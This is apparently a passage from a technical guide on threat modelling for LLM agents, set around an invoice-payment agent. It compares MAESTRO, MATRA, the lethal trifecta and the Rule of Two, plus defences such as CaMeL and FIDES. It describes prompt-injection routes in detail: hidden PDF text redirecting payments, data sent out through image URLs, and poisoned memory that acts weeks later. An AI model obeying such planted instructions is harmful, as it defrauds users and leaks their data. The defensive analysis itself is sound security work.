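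As with ASI01, threats that share a label can need different defences. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) discusses two real incidents that both fall under "insecure plugin design", an entry in an older OWASP list. In one, an MCP server for the email service Postmark secretly copied messages to an outsider. In the other, attackers could run code through project files that GitHub Copilot read. Chu recommends checking components against a verified inventory for the Postmark case, and isolating what tools return to the agent for the Copilot case.

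A review that starts from possible losses also covers harm that involves no attacker, such as an agent misreading a digit and sending a payment to the wrong account.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO because he found older methods incomplete for agents. In his view STRIDE is a good starting point but has no categories for data poisoning or for the behaviour of autonomous agents. PASTA, a seven-stage method that takes the attacker's perspective, ranks threats well by their effect on the business but offers little guidance on AI. Huang divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The invoice agent's parts would fit roughly like this:

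| Layer | Parts of the invoice agent | Example of a threat from Huang's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave |
| 2. Data operations | Supplier records, long-term memory, document search | An attacker alters stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that fills the context and calls tools | A library contains malicious code |
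| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and networks | An attacker moves from one machine to others |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and the approval screen | An attacker falsifies monitoring data |
| 6. Security and compliance | The service account and its permissions | An attacker takes over an AI security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Suppliers, the finance employee, outside services | Someone manipulates the agent's goals |

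Layer 6 applies to all the other layers. Huang assumes that the company uses AI agents for security work, and all the threats he lists in this layer concern such agents. The invoice agent's company has none, so a reviewer following his list could miss F2, the service account that opens every supplier's records. The later guide *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* puts ordinary access control and stored credentials in layer 6, so a reviewer using it is much less likely to miss F2.

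In Huang's six-step process, reviewers break the system into layers and look for threats, first within each layer and then across layers. They then rate likelihood and impact, plan countermeasures, and monitor the system once those are in place. An online playbook, also titled MAESTRO, expands the process into ten phases. The playbook builds on OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies the T entries to systems with several agents.

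1. **Business context:** what the system is for, which laws apply and how much risk the company will accept.
2. **Architecture:** which layer each component belongs to, and how data moves between components.
3. **Threat actors:** who might attack, with what skill and motive. A compromised agent counts as an actor.
4. **Trust boundaries:** what the system checks at each crossing.
5. **Asset flows:** where sensitive data and credentials come from, where they go and when someone deletes them.
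6. **Threats:** what can go wrong in each layer, and then across layers.
7. **Mitigations:** which measures could prevent, detect, correct or deter each threat.
8. **Code validation:** whether those measures exist in the source code.
9. **Residual risk:** what remains, and which named person accepts it.
10. **Output:** a report and a schedule of repairs.

In phase 6, reviewers check each layer against threats T1 to T15 from OWASP's list. MAESTRO's *Overview* presents the method as a complement to that list. At each layer, reviewers also consider four features of agents: agents can give different outputs for the same input, act without approval for each step, hold their own credentials, and exchange messages with other agents or tools. The playbook adds its own threats, numbered T16 to T47. Its T16 and T17 are different threats from OWASP's T16 and T17.

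In phase 7, reviewers rank countermeasures by multiplying a threat's severity, its likelihood and the gap in implementation, then dividing by the cost of the fix. A cheap measure against a serious, unaddressed threat therefore ranks high. Phase 8 is meant to keep reviewers from counting measures that haven't been implemented. If a company buys its agent from a vendor and cannot see the code, reviewers treat every countermeasure as planned, not implemented, unless the vendor supplies evidence such as an independent audit.

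### Threats that cross layers

Reviewing one entry at a time, as the previous section described, can miss flaws that are most dangerous together. MAESTRO has a step for examining how flaws combine. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the container that runs an agent (layer 4) and uses that access to put false data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The data then corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1).

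MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* describes a failure with no attacker. A model that handles expense claims generates a false rule that expenses under $1,000 need no receipt, although the real policy requires one for anything above $25. The software saves the false rule, and a later search retrieves it as if it were company policy. An employee then submits a $950 claim without a receipt, and the agent approves and pays it.

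A reviewer who looked only at the model would note that models sometimes make things up. A reviewer of the data store would probably protect it from outsiders and overlook the agent as a source of false data. A reviewer of the tools would find nothing wrong, because the agent called the approval tool as its developers intended. Reviewers can see the loss only by following the invented rule from one layer to the next. MAESTRO's *Case Studies* describes this and its other examples as plausible scenarios, not reports of incidents.

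The redirected payment at the invoice agent also crosses several layers. A forged email comes from outside (layer 7), the framework puts it in the context (layer 3), the agent saves the account number (layer 2) and the approver sees a misleading summary (layer 5). Someone reviewing only layer 5 might find the number of approval requests manageable and look no further.

The playbook gives seven patterns to look for, such as poisoned data leading an agent to act wrongly and pass the error on. These patterns are themselves a short threat list, and none of them exactly matches the redirected payment. Seven layers also produce 21 possible pairs, and longer chains add more combinations. Following each data flow from an outsider to an action is more practical than checking every combination, and it will catch routes the patterns leave out.

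Some practitioners use layers and threat lists together. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider uses OWASP's numbers to record the type of threat and MAESTRO's layers to check whether he has covered every component.

### How long an attack takes to act

Chu's survey also divides an agent system into seven layers, but they differ from MAESTRO's. Chu's layers are the foundation model, reasoning (which Chu calls the cognitive layer), memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of installed components, and governance. Memory and tools each have their own layer, which suits the invoice agent. The layer numbers do not match either. For example, layer 4 is tool execution in Chu's survey but infrastructure in MAESTRO.

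Chu argues that a defence in one layer cannot detect an attack in another. The proof assumes that the defence reads data from only one layer and that the attacker's material appears only in a different one. The defence then receives the same input whether or not an attack is under way, so it is no more likely to raise an alarm during an attack. The argument is valid, but the second assumption fails for the invoice agent, where a forged account number passes through the email, the context, the memory and the payment call. A check at any of these points could catch it. A review should therefore establish which data each control reads. A filter on incoming email, for example, does not read what the agent later retrieves from memory.

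The survey's more useful addition is time. Chu sorts attacks by the gap between the moment an attacker plants something and the moment it does harm:

- **Instantaneous:** the harm occurs in the same call to the model, as when a hidden instruction in an invoice triggers a payment at once.
- **Within a session:** the planted text influences later steps of the same task.
- **Across sessions:** the agent saves the text and acts on it in a later task.
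- **Not tied to sessions:** the cause lies in the model's training and waits for a trigger, or the agent's behaviour drifts gradually with no single cause.

Chu numbers these classes T1 to T4, which again have nothing to do with OWASP's labels.

A hypothetical helpdesk agent shows why the gap matters. A customer submits a ticket with a PDF that contains an instruction, in tiny text, to approve future refunds above $500 without verification. The agent stores the instruction and sends an ordinary reply. Six weeks later, it retrieves the instruction while handling another request and pays a $2,000 refund. Each session's log looks routine, so an investigator who reads only one finds nothing wrong.

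F3, the invoice agent's unchecked memory, allows the same kind of delay. For each store, a reviewer using Chu's classes would ask how long text from an outsider can remain there and whether anyone could trace it to its source. If every note on a supplier linked to the email it came from, an investigator could connect the forged message to the payment made three weeks later.

Research has concentrated on faster attacks. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of seven layers and four time classes, placing some in more than one cell. Of the 144 entries, 105 concern attacks that act immediately or within a session. Slower attacks in the top three layers account for only 9 entries, or 6.3 per cent, although they occupy 6 of the 28 cells. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests the two slowest classes, so a team that relies on benchmark results learns little about delayed attacks.

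These figures describe published research, not how often attacks occur. Chu coded all the papers alone, did not measure agreement with a second coder, and claims the counts are accurate to within one paper per cell at best. The search also left out most vendor advisories and conference talks, where practitioners often report attacks. The claim that the neglected area holds the most severe threats rests on Chu's judgement, because paper counts don't measure severity.

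### MATRA: from possible losses to attack paths

MATRA adapts a general guide to risk assessment from NIST. It has four stages.

For the system analysis, reviewers collect design documents, source code and configuration, and draw a data flow diagram. They use the diagram to list the assets, which are the things worth protecting, such as databases, credentials and the ability to send messages in someone's name.

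**Impact assessment.** The people responsible for the system then judge how the business would be affected if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. They rate the damage Low, Moderate or High. High means major disruption or significant losses, with a recovery that is slow or may be impossible. The reviewers consider accidents as well as attackers who have a motive and a way in. The result is a set of impact scenarios, each with a specific asset and harm.

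An **attack tree** is a diagram that breaks a harmful outcome down into the ways of bringing it about. In MATRA, the outcome is at the root. Below it are the objectives, all of which an attacker must achieve. Each objective branches into techniques, such as indirect prompt injection, and each technique branches into vectors, which are concrete routes through the system under review, such as a support email. Reviewers consult threat lists, such as those from OWASP and MITRE, at the technique level.

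**Risk.** For each vector, the reviewers compare the attacker's capability with the skill the attack requires. If the capability is sufficient, the fit is High. One level short makes it Moderate, and two levels short Low. They then estimate how likely the attack is to succeed against the existing controls, which Van hamme and colleagues call the residual success likelihood. With Low counted as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3, the published table for combining the two ratings amounts to adding them:

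| Fit + residual success | Likelihood of the vector |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Low |
| 4 | Moderate |
| 5 or 6 | High |

An objective takes the likelihood of its easiest vector, because an attacker will choose that one. The scenario then takes the lowest likelihood among its objectives, because all of them must succeed:

Likelihood of scenario = minimum over objectives (maximum over vectors)

Risk is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 3. The possible scores are 1 (very low), 2 (low), 3 and 4 (moderate), 6 (high) and 9 (very high). For accidents, the reviewers replace the attacker's fit with the inherent probability of the error, and the final likelihood cannot exceed that probability.

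The score reflects only the easiest path, so the reviewers also look at the whole tree. A design with six open paths is worse than a design with one, even if both score 9.

### The OpenClaw case study

Van hamme and colleagues apply the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In their example, a developer who runs an online booking platform alone has installed OpenClaw on a workstation and gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent reads and answers customers' support emails, browses the web, edits files, keeps a long-term memory and runs commands. Those commands can read and change the production database, which also serves the website, the payment process and the reports. A file in the agent's workspace contains the database password. The sandbox, a container that isolates commands from the rest of the computer, is off by default.

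The assessment identifies seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of them with High impact. It considers four threat sources: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. Van hamme and colleagues give detailed scores for three scenarios:

| Scenario and source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaks (malicious customer) | Default | High | 9 |
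| | Sandbox without network access | High | 9 |
| | Sandbox, list of permitted email recipients and filtered output | Low | 3 |
| Database becomes unavailable (competitor) | Default | High | 9 |
| | Limits on database queries | Low | 3 |
| Booking records become corrupted (accident) | Default | Moderate | 6 |
| | Read-only access to the database | Low | 3 |

Every rating in this table is an expert judgement rather than the result of attacks on a running copy of OpenClaw, so the fall from 9 to 3 is not a measured reduction in successful attacks.

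In the data leak, a customer sends a support email whose attachment contains hidden instructions. The agent reads it, queries other customers' records and sends them out. The sandbox blocks one route, a command that uploads data to a website, but the agent can still send email because the messaging tool runs outside the container. The agent can also put the data in an image URL in its Telegram reply. Telegram fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker without the developer clicking anything. Because these two routes remain, sandboxing alone leaves the score at 9. It does make the tree smaller, but reviewers can see that benefit only by looking at the whole attack surface.

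To reach 3, the developer has to restrict email recipients and filter web addresses out of replies. The Low rating for email is doubtful because the attacker in this scenario is a customer. The agent's job includes answering customers, so a list that permits all customers' addresses would also permit the attacker's. The control works only if the developer makes the list narrower than the task seems to require or has someone check the replies.

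In the accident, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that doesn't check whether bookings are unpaid, so it cancels paid ones too. Customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment process attempts refunds. Read-only access, an example of least privilege (giving software no more rights than it needs), prevents this, but it also prevents the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. The score does not count that loss of function. Van hamme and colleagues mention an alternative that lets the agent make changes but requires a person to confirm each one before the database saves it.

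The accident's starting score of 6 also depends on the method's rule that each scenario takes the highest impact rating across all sources. The impact assessment rates accidental corruption of the database as Moderate and deliberate corruption as High, so the accident is scored as High. With a Moderate rating, its risk would be 4 by default and 2 with read-only access. Read-only access lowers the risk with either rating, but the choice of rating matters when comparing the accident with other risks.

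From these cases, Van hamme and colleagues conclude that developers should put most of their effort into limiting what an agent can do after an attacker has misled it. They rate the chance of injection High in every version of the data leak, because the agent has to read customers' emails. The controls that lower the score all act later in the attack path.

### An attack tree for a fraudulent payment

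The same method works on the invoice agent. Suppose the impact scenario is that 40,000 euros is paid into a fraudster's account. The finance director rates the impact High because the company may never recover the money. The fraudster has little technical skill but knows the company's mailbox address and the name of a supplier.

The attack succeeds only if the payment request contains the fraudster's account number (objective A) and the finance employee approves it (objective B). The control under test is a better approval screen. It shows the account the tool is about to pay next to the account in a register that only finance staff can edit, and it highlights any difference.

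| Objective and vector | Skill needed | Fit | Residual success, without → with control | Likelihood, without → with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: A forged email announces a new account, and the agent stores it | Low | High | High → High | High → High |
| A: Hidden text in a PDF supplies the account | Moderate | Moderate | High → High | High → High |
| A: An intruder changes the supplier records | High | Low | Moderate → Moderate | Low → Low |
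| B: The employee relies on the agent's summary | Low | High | High → Low | High → Moderate |
| B: A caller posing as the supplier persuades the employee | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate → Moderate | Moderate → Moderate |

Without the control, both objectives have a High likelihood, so the risk is 3 × 3 = 9. The control lowers the likelihood of objective B to Moderate. The scenario's likelihood is the lower of the two, so the risk falls to 2 × 3 = 6. These ratings are also illustrative judgements.

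A stronger on-screen warning cannot lower the result further. A High fit counts as 3 and the lowest residual success as 1, so the total is at least 4, which is Moderate. On MATRA's scale, an attack that the fraudster is fully capable of therefore never drops to Low while it remains in the tree. The same arithmetic affects the OpenClaw study. Its Low likelihood for the competitor's database attack follows from the published tables only if the attack requires high skill. If a moderately skilled competitor could carry it out, the risk with query limits would be 6 instead of 3.

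The tree also shows a gap at the approval threshold. A payment of 9,000 euros needs no approval, so an attacker doesn't have to achieve objective B and the new screen has no effect. If the company rates that loss as Moderate, the risk is 3 × 2 = 6 both before and after the change. A fraudster could also send several such invoices.

A payment tool that accepted only a supplier's ID and looked up the account number in the register would address both cases. Emails and PDFs could no longer supply an account number, so the reviewers would delete those vectors. They would have to add a new one for a caller who persuades finance staff to change the register. If staff always ring back on a known number, that vector has Moderate fit and Low residual success, so its overall rating is Low. The risk then falls to 3 for the large payment and 2 for the small one.

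### Is the extra effort worthwhile?

Huang criticises PASTA for being complex and resource-intensive, but the MAESTRO playbook has three more phases than PASTA has stages. MAESTRO's *Quick Reference* estimates 2 to 5 days for a full analysis, 1 to 2 days for a standard one and 2 to 4 hours for a lightweight one. The invoice agent needs the full analysis because it handles confidential contracts. A company with twenty such agents would need 40 to 100 days of work, whereas reading through a threat list takes an afternoon per agent.

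In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, a practitioner recalls that most teams read the MAESTRO paper, agreed with it and went back to their usual code scanners. The post proposes automating threat modelling with a tool that its author helped build. The playbook similarly suggests having an AI assistant draft the threats, countermeasures, residual risks and final report for people to review. This saves writing time, but someone still has to supply accurate information about the system, and the company must be willing to send its design details to the assistant's provider.

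A team can also do a smaller review. MAESTRO's *Quickstart* describes a 30-minute version, using invoice processing as its example. It produces 10 to 15 threats, with a way to prevent and a way to detect each serious one, but is not presented as a complete threat model. MATRA limits the work by leaving out attackers without a credible motive or route and by building trees only for the most serious outcomes. For the invoice agent, one tree about fraudulent payments would probably be worth the effort, but building a tree for every possible fault would not.

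### Are the likelihoods guesses?

Reviewers have to rely partly on judgement when assessing prompt injection, because the attack success rate measured on one agent is a poor guide to the rate on another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 1,054 test cases on 30 agents, in which attackers succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. It also notes that studies of prompt injection use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that many real agents must follow instructions they find while working, such as those in a configuration file, so the openings for attackers depend on the task.

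An attack with a moderate success rate can deserve a High rating when the attacker can keep trying. If one forged email in four succeeded, and each attempt were independent, a fraudster who sent ten would have a 94 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that resists one version of a message may resist similar ones.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on expert judgement, but reply that the scales are deliberately coarse and that anyone can inspect and challenge the rating at each point of the tree. With a coarse scale, some disagreements don't change the result. In the payment tree, the forged email remains High whether the reviewers rate its residual success Moderate or High. But the benefit of the new approval screen depends entirely on one rating. If the reviewers choose Moderate instead of Low because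 they think busy employees will sometimes miss the warning, the risk stays at 9.

*Threat Modeling for Optimal Enterprise Protections Against Known Cybersecurity Threats* cites an older warning by Cox that risk matrices like these can be "worse than useless", because they distinguish poorly between risks and can lead organisations to spend money in the wrong place. In the payment tree, for example, the large and small payments both score 6 with the new screen, although the loss from the large payment would be bigger and less likely, so the company can't use the score to decide which to deal with first.

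The minimum and maximum rules also introduce errors. The minimum rule can overestimate an attacker's chance of success. If two independent steps each succeed half the time, both succeed only a quarter of the time, but the rule gives one half. The maximum rule can underestimate the chance, because several moderate routes to the same objective offer better odds than any one of them, and the rule counts only the best route. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and recommend looking at the full attack surface as a partial remedy.

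A company can therefore use the scores to compare two versions of one design if it records the reasons next to each rating, but it should not read the scores as probabilities. Other researchers are trying to replace judgement with data. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) derives a score for prompt injection from published vulnerability records, though these describe flaws in other products. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) sets up attacks on the assistant and measures, among other things, how often its boundaries fail. For the invoice agent, the company could test the most important rating before it builds anything else. It could show finance staff fifty payments on a prototype of the new screen, five of them with altered account numbers, and count how many of those five the staff approve.

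## Reviewing a design against rules on what an agent may combine

In the OpenClaw study, Van hamme and colleagues treated a successful injection as highly likely. Some practitioners likewise assume that an attacker will eventually get any agent's model to follow a planted instruction, and they ask what the agent could then do. Two short rules, one from the programmer Simon Willison and one from Meta, limit the damage by restricting which abilities an agent may have at the same time.

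### Why assume that an injection will work?

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a language model is useful because it follows instructions in text, but that it cannot reliably rank the instructions in its context by source. Developers can tell the model to ignore commands in emails, but an attacker can phrase a command in endless ways.

Willison coined the term prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no reliable way to keep the two apart. He therefore distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web application security.

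With this assumption, a reviewer doesn't have to estimate how often the model would obey a forged email, which is the least certain rating in an attack tree. The reviewer still needs to know what text can reach the model, what data it can read and what its tools can change, but a developer can usually answer these questions from the design documents. A company with twenty agents can ask them about every agent before deciding which ones to build attack trees for.

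### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison warns against combining three abilities in one agent:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

If an agent has all three abilities, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it fetch private data and send it away. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the way the data was sent out, but they can't do that for users who combine tools themselves. The third ability is easy to overlook, because a link or, as in the OpenClaw case, an image can be enough to send data out. Sometimes one tool provides all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example,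 could read public issues, which anyone can write, as well as open private code and publish changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
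- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in a single session, without resetting its context, should not operate autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developers need another reliable way to validate them.

Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it includes changing state, such as deleting a record or making a payment. An agent that reads customers' emails and can cancel bookings in a database, but cannot send anything to anyone, passes Willison's test for data theft because it lacks his third ability. Under Meta's rule, the same agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which reports on OWASP's 2026 review of agent security, omits this difference and describes the Rule of Two as a limit on how many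 of Willison's three properties an agent may have. A reviewer who relied on that description could approve the booking agent without requiring supervision.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that an attacker tricks into forwarding a user's inbox. The developers can remove any one of the properties by having the assistant read only emails from trustworthy senders (dropping A), work in a test environment without private data (dropping B), or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (restricting C). An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

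Neither post reports an experiment. The argument for the rules is that they block a step the attack needs. This is convincing for data theft as long as the reviewer has found every route into and out of the agent.

### The invoice agent has all three properties

Anyone who knows the mailbox address can send text to the invoice agent (A). The agent can open contracts and use the payment system (B), and it can pay, send email and write to memory (C). It could leak contract terms under Willison's test, and it shouldn't run unsupervised under Meta's.

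The agent sends all emails and makes payments of up to 10,000 euros without anyone checking them, so it breaks the Rule of Two however good the approval screen is. A fraudster could get the agent to email them another supplier's prices without the finance employee's approval.

That employee's approval is the safeguard for the larger payments, but F4 weakens it because the screen shows a summary written by the same model that the attacker may have misled. Meta itself warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) adds that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing approvers where each piece of data came from, using records that an attacker cannot alter, but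 leaves the design of such screens to future work.

Exactly what an approval permits also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares two versions of an agent that needs its user's consent to send a message. In the first, consent unlocks the sending tool for one call with any content. An injected instruction can make the agent use that call to send private data, and the user's own reply then never goes out. In the second, the user approves the exact content, and the tool refuses anything else. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data equals the approved reply. The paper's proofs cover leaks and exclude hijacked actions, but the same distinction applies to payments. If the employee's click approves only "pay this supplier", the model could still choose the account number.

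Meta applies its rule to each session separately, which is a problem because F3, the unchecked long-term memory, carries content from one session to the next. A new session starts with a fresh context, but the invoice agent then loads its notes on the supplier, and one of them may have come from a stranger's email. The reviewer should therefore count long-term memory as an untrustworthy input unless something checks what goes into it.

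Dropping property A would be difficult too. The company could accept emails only from known suppliers, but invoice fraudsters pose as known suppliers, and some break into a supplier's real mailbox.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's contents.

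For the invoice agent, the plan might be to read the invoice, find the contract, pay and confirm. If that plan is fixed, an instruction in a PDF could no longer make the agent search other suppliers' contracts. But the plan already includes payment, and the account number comes from the PDF, so a fixed plan does little about F1.

A stricter version takes tools away before the agent reads untrusted text. Dongol models agents with a fixed plan and a monitor that allows or denies every tool call, and compares each one with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent counts as secure if an injection lets an attacker learn nothing about the user's data that the attacker couldn't also learn from the reference agent. Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently revokes every tool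 an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance.

The timing matters because if a plan locks the sending tool only after the agent has read an email, an injected message can go out before the lock takes effect. But if the invoice agent lost its payment and email tools whenever it opened an invoice, it would be secure but unable to do its job. Dongol points out that a monitor that denies every call also passes the test, so a team has to check separately whether the agent can still complete its task.

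*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler, related pattern, in which the model chooses the tools it needs at the start and loses access to the rest. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended agent and 20 against the agent with fewer tools.

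How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fully fixed plan depends on the work. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks by whether the agent's next step depends on what it reads. It did in 5 per cent of the office tasks and 43.8 per cent of the banking tasks. An agent that cannot change its plan has to leave those tasks undone or ask a person.

### Separating the reader from the planner

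In the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, one model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A second, quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them. When the quarantined model extracts an email address, for instance, the software stores it under a name such as $VAR. The planning model can then call a tool to send a message to $VAR without receiving the address itself.

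The invoice agent's quarantined model would read the PDF and return an amount and an account number. The planning model would tell the payment tool to use those two values, so a hidden instruction such as "ignore the contract and pay at once" would never reach the planning model. The fraudster could still supply a false account number, which the software would pass on unchanged.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that avoids even this. It has to find this month's invoices among many files. A separate model examines each file and may answer only yes or no, so at worst a malicious file is mistaken for an invoice. This works because the task needs only a yes or no from each file. That wouldn't be enough for a payment agent, which has to get an account number from somewhere.

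Dongol also warns that an attacker may control the quarantined model's answer, which can depend on everything the model receives in the query. If the company gives the model all its contracts along with one supplier's invoice, the answer could contain another supplier's prices disguised as an invoice reference.

Costa and colleagues tested a strict form of the separation, in which the planning model works only with stored values and has no quarantined model. No injection succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 98.8 to 57.4 per cent in banking and from 93.3 to 38.1 per cent in Slack.

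### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent works. One label records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted. Another records who may read the data. If a text is derived from two documents, only people allowed to read both may read it.

Ordinary software checks the labels against a policy before each consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first permits an action only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. It can also require particular values, such as an account number, to be trusted. The second permits an outgoing message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

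Suppose supplier A's contract is labelled as readable by "our company and A", and an email from supplier B as readable by "our company and B". If the invoice agent writes a reply based on both, only our company may read it, so the software blocks the agent from sending it to B, even if B's email has completely fooled the model. For F3, the software would have to save the untrusted label with the note, so that the account number is still marked untrusted three weeks later.

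FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, combines labels with the two-model separation. It hides untrusted results from the planning model. The planning model can query them through a quarantined model, or it can open them directly and lose some of its permissions. The table below is for GPT-4o, and its last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
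|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stop the attacks but also prevent the agent from completing some tasks, and FIDES recovers some of those. Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completes 84 per cent of tasks, the basic agent with checks 42 per cent and FIDES with checks 50 per cent. A stronger model narrows the gap with the unprotected agent. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41. Many of the remaining failures were intentional, such as refusing to make a bank transfer requested in a file, and the invoice agent's whole job is close to that case.

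The zeros leave out three attacks that the benchmark's own scoring counted as successful against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspecting them. They exclude, among other cases, attacks that change a text without changing the agent's steps. On the invoice agent, such an attack could produce a false summary on the approval screen or, unless the policy also checks the values passed to tools, a wrong account number. A company adopting this approach would have to write that check into the policy for its payment tool.

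*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing tracking methods also slow agents down substantially, and that researchers still lack good principles for deciding when software may safely relax a label.

### CaMeL and the price of approvals

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses all three ideas. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside data. A quarantined model processes untrusted text while the program runs, and an interpreter tracks the data and checks tool calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) summarises tests on AgentDojo in which CaMeL was much more secure than restricting tools or marking untrusted text in the prompt, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

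A later test found that CaMeL reduced usefulness much more. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) generated new attack cases, which succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time with no defence. CaMeL let through 2.5 per cent of attacks but scored only 27.5 per cent for usefulness. PromptArmor, a filter, let through 7.5 per cent and scored 90 per cent for usefulness. All of these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a set of about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL and PromptArmor differed by two successful attacks, too few to rank their security with confidence, but the difference in usefulness is hard to attribute to chance.

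How a team implements such a design also matters. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style gate on agents that run computer commands, and the gate hardly changed the attackers' success rate. Progent, another system that restricts what tools an agent may use, reduced usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models measured. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations, and the gate left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. A reviewer who sees "CaMeL-style" in a design document should therefore ask which parts of CaMeL the developers kept.

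Kolluri and colleagues object to how researchers usually measure the loss of usefulness. Studies tend to compare a protected agent that works without help with an unprotected one that would, in any serious deployment, ask a person before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues counted those approvals. With the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every such action completed 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 59.1 per cent for their own system, Prudentia, which tells the planning model about the policies. Fewer requests should also reduce the fatigue that makes people approve without looking.

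The results assume that the person always recognises and rejects an attack, which the invoice agent's approver cannot do. Prudentia's option of having a person vouch for a whole document has the same problem. One approval of an email with ten tasks can replace ten separate approvals. But if an employee vouched for a PDF with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background, the agent would treat that instruction as trusted.

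### Does the architecture change the outcome?

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared two common ways of connecting a model to its tools. In function calling, the application describes the tools to the model and runs them itself. With MCP, separate servers run the tools. The study ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models, using finance and healthcare tools and the default settings. The attacks ranged from prompt injection to tampering with the data that programs exchange.

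Attacks succeeded in 73.5 per cent of cases with function calling and 62.59 per cent with MCP. The ranking depended on the type of attack:

| Type of attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% |
| Aimed at the language model | 59% | 68.28% |

This supports the claim that architecture affects which attacks work, since the models and tools were the same. It doesn't support a simple recommendation to use MCP, which did worse against the attacks that matter most for the invoice agent. The experiment also didn't test the Rule of Two or any isolation pattern.

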